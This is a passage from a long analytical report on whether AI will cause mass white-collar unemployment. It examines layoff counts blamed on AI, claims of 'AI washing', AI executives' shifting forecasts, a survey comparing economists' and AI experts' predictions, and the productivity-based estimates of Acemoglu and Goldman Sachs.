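| Blamed on AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | up 160% |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | down 51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | down 41% |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% | |

AI's share of announced job cuts grew faster than the number of cuts blamed on it, because cuts for other reasons fell by half. Government employers, who had announced very large cuts in 2025, accounted for about half of that drop. If cuts for other reasons had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 11 percent.

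Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, an increase too large to be explained by a month's improvement in AI. A few large announcements can make up most of a month's total. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Ohio, where it is based, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and consumer products companies nationwide had 16,807. Procter & Gamble's four-year plan therefore probably accounted for most of the industry's November total, and perhaps most of the AI total too.

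US employers attribute an average of about 12,900 job cuts a month to AI, less than 1 percent of the 1.7 million people they lay off in a typical month. Amodei's predicted losses, spread over five years, would average about 33,000 jobs a month on Sloan's estimate and 217,000 on ITIF's. The cuts attributed to AI are nearly 40 percent of Sloan's monthly figure and 6 percent of ITIF's, and many of them are not entry-level office jobs.

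### Why a company might blame AI for other cuts

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs that have another cause. In a January 2026 report, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*). An employer that hired too many people during the pandemic can look modern instead of mistaken by attributing its layoffs to AI. Oxford Economics put AI's share of announced cuts in 2025 at 4.5 percent, slightly below the share implied by Challenger's totals. Employers blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000 cuts, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI.

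Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, gives a similar explanation. She told Rogelberg that it is easier for a chief executive to say that the world is changing quickly and the company must adapt than to admit to shareholders that they misjudged tariffs, immigration or interest rates.

Oxford Economics and Gimbel show that companies have a reason to exaggerate, but neither measures how many do. The best evidence that exaggeration is common comes from comparing what companies announce with what executives tell researchers. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment at their firms. The comparison is imperfect because a few very large companies can announce tens of thousands of cuts while most firms change nothing, and because the survey came out before most of the 2026 announcements.

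Some companies avoid mentioning AI when they cut jobs. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, which brought its total since October to more than 30,000. It was investing heavily in AI at the time, but said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy. Investors may approve when a company blames AI for job cuts, but employees and politicians may not.

AI can also cause layoffs without doing anyone's work. Sophia Velastegui, Microsoft's former chief AI officer, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that AI is expensive and that layoffs can help pay for it. She added that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any staff cuts. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people after projecting at least $125 billion of AI investment for the year. Even if each of them cost the company $500,000 a year, the savings would be about $4 billion, or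 3 percent of that investment. Layoffs like these may please shareholders who worry about the spending, but they pay for little of it and provide almost no evidence about whether AI can do the jobs.

AI and the economy can also both contribute to the same job cut, as when a company loses sales and replaces part of its staff with AI to save money. Gimbel expects the next big test to come in a recession, when companies have more reason to automate. She cites British mill owners, who rushed to invest in machinery when the Napoleonic Wars restricted trade. Challenger's categories appear not to overlap, so a cut with both causes has to go under one of them.

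### Posts that employers leave empty

Challenger's count could also be too low, because a company that leaves a post empty has no layoff to announce. If a bank planned to hire 500 graduates but hires 300 because AI can do some of the work, 200 entry-level jobs disappear and the count does not change. Most of the companies Anthropic interviewed were hiring less because of AI, but hardly any had eliminated a job that someone held. If other employers are doing the same, the count misses most of AI's effect on junior jobs.

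Eight times a year, the Federal Reserve's Beige Book summarizes what businesses and other local contacts tell the Fed's twelve regional banks about economic conditions, without naming the contacts. In the November 2025 edition, a few firms said AI had replaced entry-level positions or had made their existing staff productive enough for them to hire less. Firms have little to gain from trying to impress investors anonymously, so this evidence is less open to the charge of AI washing. But it is very limited, because the report does not give the number of firms and the Fed does not choose its contacts as a representative sample.

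Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without knowing it or having any reason to report it. When an insurer replaces an outside call center with AI, the call center lays off its staff because it has lost a contract. A small accounting firm that cuts staff after losing clients to a competitor with better software will blame weak demand. Challenger would probably classify both layoffs under "economic conditions".

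AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons, mainly inflates the count of layoffs attributed to AI. The count also omits jobs that employers leave unfilled, which mainly hides losses among people who have not yet started work. Nobody has measured either error well enough to correct for it. Even if every employer were honest, the count would be a poor test of Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs because it would still omit the unfilled ones.

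### What AI companies see among their own staff

On the Davos panel in January 2026, Hassabis said he expected AI to start affecting junior jobs and internships that year, and that he could perhaps feel a slowdown in such hiring at his own company. Amodei imagined Anthropic needing fewer junior staff further in the future. Both men are well placed to know about hiring at their companies, but Hassabis described an impression and Amodei an expectation, and neither gave a number. Anthropic's later study of its own workforce is firmer evidence. It found that junior jobs had become a smaller share of technical hiring.

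AI companies are unusual employers. Much of their work is writing code, which a computer can test within seconds, while a law firm may not learn for years that a contract was badly drafted. Their staff build the AI tools and know how to use them, and the companies have few old systems to work around. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. Most other businesses were still well short of that in January.

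Even in software, fewer juniors at one company doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall. Axios reported that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up more than 18 percent in May 2026 from a year earlier, while all openings were down 4.3 percent. Many of the software openings may have been for experienced engineers, so graduates could still face a bad market. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies will soon need far fewer programmers of every kind.

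Job cuts in insurance are a better guide to ordinary office work. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026, the most on record for the industry and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate named AI as a factor in its reductions. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that makes the count, said the change in November was that insurers and consumer goods makers were citing AI, "not just technology companies". One month doesn't establish a trend, but if AI spreads from software to other office work, insurance is a likely place for it to appear because so much of the work is processing documents.

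*At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast* (Kahn, 2026) suggests that few other chief executives there shared Amodei's sense of urgency. Executives outside the AI industry know much more than AI executives about how long it takes to reorganize a bank or a factory, though they know less about the next generation of models.

### Amodei after January 2026

In May 2026 Amodei seemed to change his mind. At an Anthropic event for the financial industry, he cited the Jevons paradox and said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent "expands to be 100% of what people do", making them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg presented this as a new narrative, but noted that Amodei qualified it almost immediately. Amodei said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain might suffer a "big disruption". He also said companies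 could choose to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, and that the second option "requires creativity".

Amodei sounded more pessimistic a month later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that there is "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI broadly replicates human thinking. He denies wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and says Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with the staff they have. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, treats Amodei's successive statements as a retreat followed by a new escalation.

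Amodei's May and June statements differ less than that suggests. In a footnote to the essay, he writes that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage, the same reservation he voiced in May. In both months he accepted that the economists' mechanisms exist but doubted that they would work quickly enough.

The word "enduring" adds a claim about duration to his 2025 prediction, which was only about how high unemployment might go. The footnote about pace doesn't support that claim, since Amodei had conceded in January that speed alone would not prevent a recovery. His remark about human thinking is more relevant, because the losses would last only if AI could do the new jobs too.

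Amodei kept his forecast despite using softer language in May. His essay gives no unemployment rate or date. But in an ABC News interview at about the same time, he repeated his original figures, including unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He also told Bloomberg that he was "still of the same order of concern".

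Anthropic's official position is more guarded than its chief executive's. In a policy framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) writes that some displacement may be an intrinsic consequence of AI, "though we cannot say how much". The framework proposes different policies for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and worse, without saying how likely each is. At about 10 percent, the company would support government rules that slow the displacement of workers if they apply to every firm, because a company that held back alone would lose business to the others. It also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*).

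Anthropic's head of economics reported in July that AI had not materially raised unemployment. In September, Amodei called for slower AI development for safety reasons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). In December, he again raised employment risks, saying they might limit how fast the United States can deploy AI, but he opposed a pause by the American industry alone, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026).

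### Altman's reversal and Huang's dismissal

Sam Altman of OpenAI moved further toward the economists' view. In June 2025 he had warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. In May 2026 he told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He now thought a jobs apocalypse was unlikely. *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (Small, 2026) reports that his experience with automatic AI replies on Slack and email helped persuade him. He concluded that he had underestimated the "human part" of work.

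Altman's views had been mixed all along. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) described him as largely optimistic that people would find new jobs. Two months later he said AI would soon do a chief executive's work better than he could (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*). His admission in May is evidence that someone with early access to the best models had expected faster job losses than occurred. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because he was comparing his expectations with what had happened so far, which anyone could see in the employment records.

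Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the forecast altogether. The News International reports that he called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accused executives who make such claims of having a "God complex". As reported, he was attacking a much broader claim than Amodei's, which covers only half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Huang also argues that the pessimists confuse jobs with tasks. Garicano makes the same argument in more detail, though it holds better for senior staff than for juniors. Amodei replied that he had spent five pages of his January essay on the difference between jobs and tasks, and blamed short clips on social media for giving people the impression of a marketing stunt.

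### Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

Critics who suspect that Amodei's warnings are marketing have a plausible case. Saying that AI could replace half of junior office workers also implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Amodei rejects the charge and writes that people worry about AI because its risks are real. The warnings also hurt Anthropic by inviting regulation and public hostility, and few companies attract business by telling people that they may lose their jobs.

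AI executives can benefit from reassuring the public as much as from warning it. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) linked the softer tone both men took in May to their companies' plans to go public. Lichtenberg said Amodei might have changed his mind, but noted that Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and had reason to sound less alarming. The planned share sale does little to explain why Amodei resumed his warnings within weeks, while Anthropic was still preparing to go public. It explains Altman's change in tone better, though he may have noticed that the job losses had not arrived. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI and would suffer if public fear led governments to restrict it. But Nvidia would also gain if investors believed that AI could do half of all work, so Huang's commercial interest could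 have explained the opposite statement equally well.

Labor economists usually have less money at stake, but their profession's habits favor caution. They learn from past predictions of mass unemployment, which failed. They publish what they can establish with data, so their studies of AI describe systems that companies have already replaced. An economist may also lose more standing by wrongly predicting a catastrophe than by failing, along with most colleagues, to foresee one. Not all of them are independent. Some work for or advise AI companies, and others work for banks such as Goldman Sachs, which earn fees when technology companies sell shares.

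None of these motives makes a forecast false. Suppose someone puts the chance of mass unemployment at 10 percent before hearing Amodei's warning. If he would certainly give that warning whether or not mass unemployment was coming, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. If he would certainly warn of a real danger but be only half as likely to warn otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 18 percent. A commercial motive is a reason to give his warning less weight, but not to lower the estimate below 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to Huang's reassurance.

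Amodei and Altman both expect that AI will soon do most kinds of office work very well. Their agreement deserves some weight because both have worked with unreleased models, even though both sell AI. They disagree about whether people will still have enough to do, and running an AI company gives neither much of an advantage over a labor economist on that question.

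## What each group forecasts when asked the same questions

Amodei, Altman and the economists who disagree with them usually answer different questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to economists, people who work on AI, skilled forecasters and the public. The typical forecasts were close together. Neither the economists nor the AI professionals expected unemployment to reach 10 percent, even if AI advanced very fast.

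### Five groups and three scenarios

The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers who work on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues combine the AI company employees and policy researchers in most results and call them "AI experts". The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

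Respondents first forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They then forecast it again under each of three scenarios for AI progress, and estimated how likely each scenario was.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Average chance according to economists |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; robots wash dishes as fast as people | 47% |
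| Rapid | Surpasses freelance programmers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers; robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

In the scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether employers would use the technology. The rapid scenario therefore assumes the first of Amodei's four premises, capability, but leaves adoption, job creation and re-employment open.

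### Nearly the same forecasts

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress (average) | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
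| Yearly economic growth, late 2040s, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Labor force participation was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Economists' and AI experts' forecasts for 2030 differ by a tenth of a percentage point. For 2050, economists forecast lower participation than AI experts do, unless AI progress is rapid. The clearest difference is over economic growth. AI experts expect rapid AI progress to raise it considerably more than economists do.

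Economists think AI will probably improve a great deal by 2030, yet their economic forecasts stay close to past trends. The most common reason they gave in writing was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They expected generative AI to assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, or with 24 percent if progress is rapid. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI can outdo most office workers, they expect it to have no part in three-quarters of working hours, so they have little reason to expect mass unemployment that year.

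Economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow and 55.0 percent if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference to AI. It comes to about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. The number attributable to AI could be higher, because the economists' slow-progress forecast is already about 3 points below the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of about 62 percent. Either the economists expect an older or less willing workforce than the budget office does, or they think even slow AI progress will push some people out of work.

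### Unemployment of 6 percent, but fewer people working

The median economist expects unemployment of 5 percent in 2030, or 6 percent if AI progress is rapid. Under rapid progress, economists still expect 6 percent in 2050, while AI experts expect 8 percent. Amodei's prediction of 10 to 20 percent is higher than any of these, even though the 2050 forecasts assume the kind of AI he expects and allow employers two decades to adopt it. For people aged 20 to 24, economists expect 9.5 percent unemployment in 2030, or 11 percent under rapid progress, which is within the historical range.

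Economists' median forecast for 2030 under rapid AI progress is 6 percent unemployment, but their forecasts still imply a real risk of 10 percent. Respondents also gave low and high forecasts, which Karger and colleagues combined into one distribution for each group. The economists' distribution has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 10 percent unemployment is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median. In a bell-shaped distribution, results at least that high occur about 9 percent of the time, and slightly more often if the upper tail is longer. Without assuming rapid progress, the same method gives a chance of roughly 2 to 5 percent. Unemployment of 20 percent is extremely unlikely with or without that assumption. AI experts are much more worried about the long run, and their forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress imply about a 30 percent chance of unemployment above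 10 percent.

Economists who assumed the kind of AI Amodei describes still put the chance of 10 percent unemployment by 2030 at only about one in ten. This bears on the AI builders' best reply to their critics, that the later premises become far more likely once AI is capable enough. The economists might be wrong, but they have considered such AI and do not think Amodei's conclusion follows within his timeframe.

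If AI progress is rapid, economists expect employment to fall about as much as it would with 10 percent unemployment, the bottom of Amodei's range. Their median forecasts of 59.1 percent labor force participation and 6 percent unemployment imply that 55.6 percent of adults would have jobs, down from 59.3 percent in the US jobs report for November 2026. Unemployment of 10 percent would leave the same share in work if nobody left today's labor force. The economists differ from Amodei mainly in expecting people without jobs to leave the labor force rather than look for work. Their forecasts for slow progress imply that 58.4 percent of adults would have jobs, so about a quarter of the fall expected under rapid progress has little to do with advanced AI. These employment shares are approximate because they combine separate medians, which may come from different economists.

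Economists also disagree with Amodei about which jobs are in danger. Business and analytical jobs made up 20.4 percent of the labor force in 2025. Under rapid progress, economists expect that share to stay at 20 or 21 percent through 2050, while skilled trades and industrial work shrink from 13 to 8 percent and care and service work grows. AI experts expect the business and analytical share to fall to 18 percent by 2050, and superforecasters expect 16 percent. A steady share would not rule out Amodei's forecast about junior staff, since firms could replace them with more experienced people. Sloan's figure of two million jobs is only about 1 percent of the labor force, but a loss of 13 million jobs, which is ITIF's count, would be hard to reconcile with a steady share.

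### Whether economists disagree about AI or about the economy

Two economists can forecast different unemployment rates because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it would do to jobs. Karger and colleagues separated these causes by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts. For this analysis, they combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario.

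| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Unemployment, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 81.0% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy in a given scenario | 15.3% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
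| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what will happen, rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what would happen to the economy in a given scenario. In the 2030 unemployment forecasts, this accounts for about 75 times as much variance as disagreement over how likely rapid progress is.

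The method can also produce the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 40 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. Both expect rapid progress to raise economic growth from around 2 percent to 6 or 8 percent. In this example, disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about its effects accounts for 3 percent.

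The size of the expected effect matters so much because of how the last row of the table works:

variance from disagreement about the scenario = variance of *p* × *d*²

A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid AI progress below about 7 percent, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to unemployment, increasing its chance from 7 to 20 percent raises an overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If it adds ten points, the same increase raises the forecast by 1.3 points.

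The economists disagree a lot about how fast AI will improve, but this hardly changes their forecasts because most expect its effects to be small. By a rough calculation from the published shares, rapid progress would have to add more than ten percentage points to unemployment before disagreement about the speed of progress mattered as much as disagreement about the economy. Amodei expects an effect of about that size. The speed of AI progress is therefore crucial for someone who accepts his view of the economy, but the typical economist in the survey would raise their 2030 unemployment forecast only from 5 to 6 percent if they became certain of rapid progress.

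Forecasts also vary more within each group than between the groups. For participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the medians of economists and AI experts are one percentage point apart, but the middle half of economists' forecasts runs from 50 to 60 percent and the middle half of AI experts' forecasts runs from 44 to 61 percent. Each group contains both optimists and pessimists, so a dispute between AI builders and economists does not describe these respondents well. However, more AI experts than economists expect a very large fall in participation.

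### Cunningham's case that the dispute is about AI

Tom Cunningham, the METR economist, had reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues quote this line from his *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compares published estimates of how much AI would add to yearly growth. The estimates range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

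Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest in the comparison, assumes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Suh's estimate is near the top, with growth of 18 percent a year, because they assume that machines will eventually do every task. Both use models in which machines take over tasks, so most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about what machines will be able to do. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham complained that Acemoglu and others effectively assume AI will not improve. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its account of the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek with which jobs AI can automate.

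Cunningham is probably right about published models but wrong about most of the people in the survey. In the rapid-progress scenario, all the economists imagined AI that surpasses people at most tasks, yet their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent, far below 18 percent. Some of the remaining gap comes from adoption, since Korinek and Suh's machines actually do all the work, while those in the scenario are only able to do most of it. Cunningham noticed a similar pattern on the forecasting website Metaculus, where users expected rapid AI progress but little economic change.

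Transformer attributes the dispute to both capability and diffusion. The survey supports the diffusion explanation, since economists cited diffusion most often as their reason for expecting modest growth, but capability plays a much smaller role in its results. The survey's decomposition groups disagreement about diffusion and disagreement about whether new jobs will appear together as disagreement about the economy, so it can't show how much each contributes.

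The scenarios may also hide some disagreement about AI, because one respondent may picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress while another pictures something far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because the written explanations suggest that respondents understood the scenarios in much the same way. Merging slow and moderate progress also hides any disagreement over which is more likely. That probably matters little for unemployment in 2030, which the median economist puts at 5 percent in both scenarios.

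### Who answered, and who did not

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey. Of these, 147 (3 percent) completed it, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. People willing to spend eight hours on forecasts about AI may differ from those who declined. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made the forecasts of labor force participation noticeably more pessimistic, though still within the margin of error.

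*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the participants as 69 "leading economists". Only two came from the group Karger and colleagues recruited as well-known economists, and 63 percent had never published in any of the discipline's top five journals. Most specialized in AI or in growth and technology, so they may know more about AI than a typical labor economist, and less about what happens to people who lose their jobs.

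The AI builders are even less well represented. Karger and colleagues chose research and engineering staff at random, so their sample is weak evidence of what chief executives think. They sent about 1,750 invitations to staff of heavily funded AI companies and startups, and about 450 to staff of the companies behind the leading models. Perhaps few of the 27 who took part, then, had seen unreleased systems like those Amodei sees. Nearly half of the "AI experts" work on policy and do not build AI. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may miss the most extreme expectations in the industry.

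The survey may also have pulled forecasts toward the past by displaying historical data prominently beside the questions. The 2030 forecasts allow very little time for adoption, because respondents forecast participation at the beginning of that year, but AI need not match the rapid scenario until the end of it. Amodei thinks comparable AI could arrive by 2027 or 2028, which would give employers two or three years to use it before his deadline. The 2050 forecasts avoid this problem, but they are still well below his range.

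### What has changed since the survey began

Part of the slow scenario looks out of date because AI has progressed quickly. In that scenario, AI can complete half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. If METR's trend continued after Claude Opus 4.5, AI reached tasks of that length in the first half of 2026, though perhaps not as cheaply and reliably as a person, and robots were further behind.

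Experts had already begun to expect faster progress by February 2026. That month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of a separate group of specialists, included a shorter version of the same questions. Karger and colleagues report results for 54 economists, 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists, among others. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The median AI expert gave it 23 percent, compared with 15 percent. Because the two surveys asked different people, the timing may not explain the whole increase.

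The panel's economic forecasts hardly differed from the survey's. Under rapid progress, its economists expected labor force participation of 59.7 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. This fits the decomposition, since most economists can come to expect faster AI without changing their view of the economy. The computer scientists were more pessimistic, with median forecasts of 57.4 percent for 2030 and 50 percent for 2050. A quarter of them expected participation of 30 percent or less by 2050, which would mean that most of today's workers had left the labor force. Of the specialist groups, the computer scientists probably come closest to Amodei's view of the scale of job losses.

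Prominent economists were nearly absent from the survey, but in May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of them a related question, whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of responses were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Eric Maskin of Harvard wrote that many jobs would surely disappear but that nobody yet knew how many new ones would replace them.

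The panel worried more about pay than about unemployment. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 13 percent disagreed. Nearly 70 percent expected much greater uncertainty about whether education would pay off. This fits the standard prediction that very capable AI would lead to low pay rather than mass unemployment. The unemployment answers are harder to interpret because the question doesn't define "substantial". An economist who expects 6 percent unemployment but sees some risk of 10 percent could reasonably answer "uncertain".

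A smaller *Wall Street Journal* survey in June required 16 leading economists to say whether they expected a net loss of jobs, a net gain or no net change. Eight expected no change, five a loss and three a gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is far too small to give precise shares.

### "We must act now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a joint statement that sounded much more alarmed than the responses to these polls. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organized it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Sixteen of the first signatories were Nobel laureates. Close to 1,800 people had endorsed the statement by the time Forbes (2026) covered it.

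ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes most of the four-sentence statement, which says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The possible results include "large-scale job displacement" and major gains in living standards. The last sentence, reproduced by the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it toward complementing people.

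The statement does not endorse Amodei's forecast. It gives no unemployment rate or probability, and its claims about AI and the economy all use "may" or "could". It also allows ten years for AI to become much more powerful, while his forecast runs to 2030. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, the average among economists in the survey, could sign it without changing any of their forecasts, because that chance of such an upheaval is reason enough to prepare.

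That helps explain why people with very different forecasts signed. The signers included Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder. In a comment published with the statement, Acemoglu called for redirecting AI to benefit workers and society, which is compatible with his low estimate of its effects. Korinek, who was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic at the time, expects far larger effects and warned that societies might have only a few years to adapt to AI.

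The signatories also include people from the AI industry. Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* lists OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Lichtenberg (2026) adds the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Commercial interest cannot explain why Acemoglu signed, since he has spent years arguing that the industry exaggerates. Cunningham, who had argued that economists mostly disagree about AI itself, said it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next". The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey would probably agree, since most of the spread in their forecasts came from their own uncertainty.

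## Where the half-point and double-digit unemployment figures come from

Survey answers rarely show the steps between better AI and a given unemployment rate, but a published model has to include them. Three calculations cover most of the range: Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity, Goldman Sachs's forecast that unemployment will rise by half a percentage point, and the scenarios that Anthropic's economists released in September 2026, the most extreme of which ends in double-digit unemployment. Goldman's forecast and the most extreme scenario differ more in how quickly AI displaces people and how long those people are out of work than in how many it displaces.

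### Acemoglu's 5 percent

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplies three numbers. About 20 percent of tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI according to the 2023 scores for GPT-4. Employers will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those within ten years, a share he took from a study of computer vision, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Based on the average from early experiments, AI saves about 27 percent of the labor cost of each of these tasks, or roughly 14 percent of the total cost.

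0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Productivity therefore rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade. Acemoglu lowers this further, to about 0.05 percent a year, because the experiments used fairly easy tasks. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

MIT Sloan describes the 5 percent as the share of tasks that AI could profitably perform. Acemoglu's remark that AI would take over or heavily assist with about 5 percent of jobs probably comes from the same figure. The distinction between tasks and jobs matters because AI could perform 5 percent of tasks, spread thinly over many occupations, without eliminating any of those occupations. The calculation doesn't produce an unemployment rate. By Goldman's rule, described below, a productivity gain of 1 percent would add only 0.3 points to unemployment even if it all came at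 once.

Two of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date because AI has advanced. The exposure scores describe a model from 2023, and the 23 percent depends on what AI cost at about that time. The price of a given level of performance has since fallen many times over. The saving per task has held up better. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind Anthropic's scenarios, assumes a saving equivalent to 26 percent in its mildest scenario and 36 percent at the start of its most extreme one.

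But the product of the first two inputs, the share of tasks that AI takes on, is not yet out of date. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. They found substantial use of Claude on tasks that make up 14 percent of the total, and assumed that AI does those tasks a tenth of the time. Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6 percent is for about 2034. He does not appear to have revised his inputs, and Korinek and colleagues still use his result as a benchmark for their mildest scenario.

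### Goldman's half a point

Goldman Sachs' economists expect AI to raise labor productivity by around 15 percent once companies have fully adopted it. *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) notes that each percentage point of productivity growth from technology has typically raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 points, and that the effect disappears after two years. If the 15 percent gain arrives evenly over ten years, productivity grows by an extra 1.5 points a year. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.3 gives a rise in the unemployment rate of 0.45 points, or about half a point.

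That result depends heavily on the gain being spread over ten years. By the same rule, unemployment would rise by 0.9 points if the gain arrived over five years, 2.3 points over two years, and 4.5 points in a single year, which would take unemployment from 4.3 percent to almost 9. The rule comes from much smaller changes, so it is unreliable for a shock that large, but there is no doubt that a faster gain would raise unemployment more. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, warned that the effects would be "much larger" if adoption came early in the decade.

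The bank has since raised its estimate of how many people AI will displace. In 2025 it expected 6 to 7 percent of workers to lose their jobs to AI, or 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. In January 2026 it kept the 6 to 7 percent estimate and put the peak rise in unemployment at 0.6 percentage points, or about a million people, according to Fortune (2026). By July it had raised the displacement estimate to 9 percent, or 15 million workers over a decade, according to the Miami Herald.

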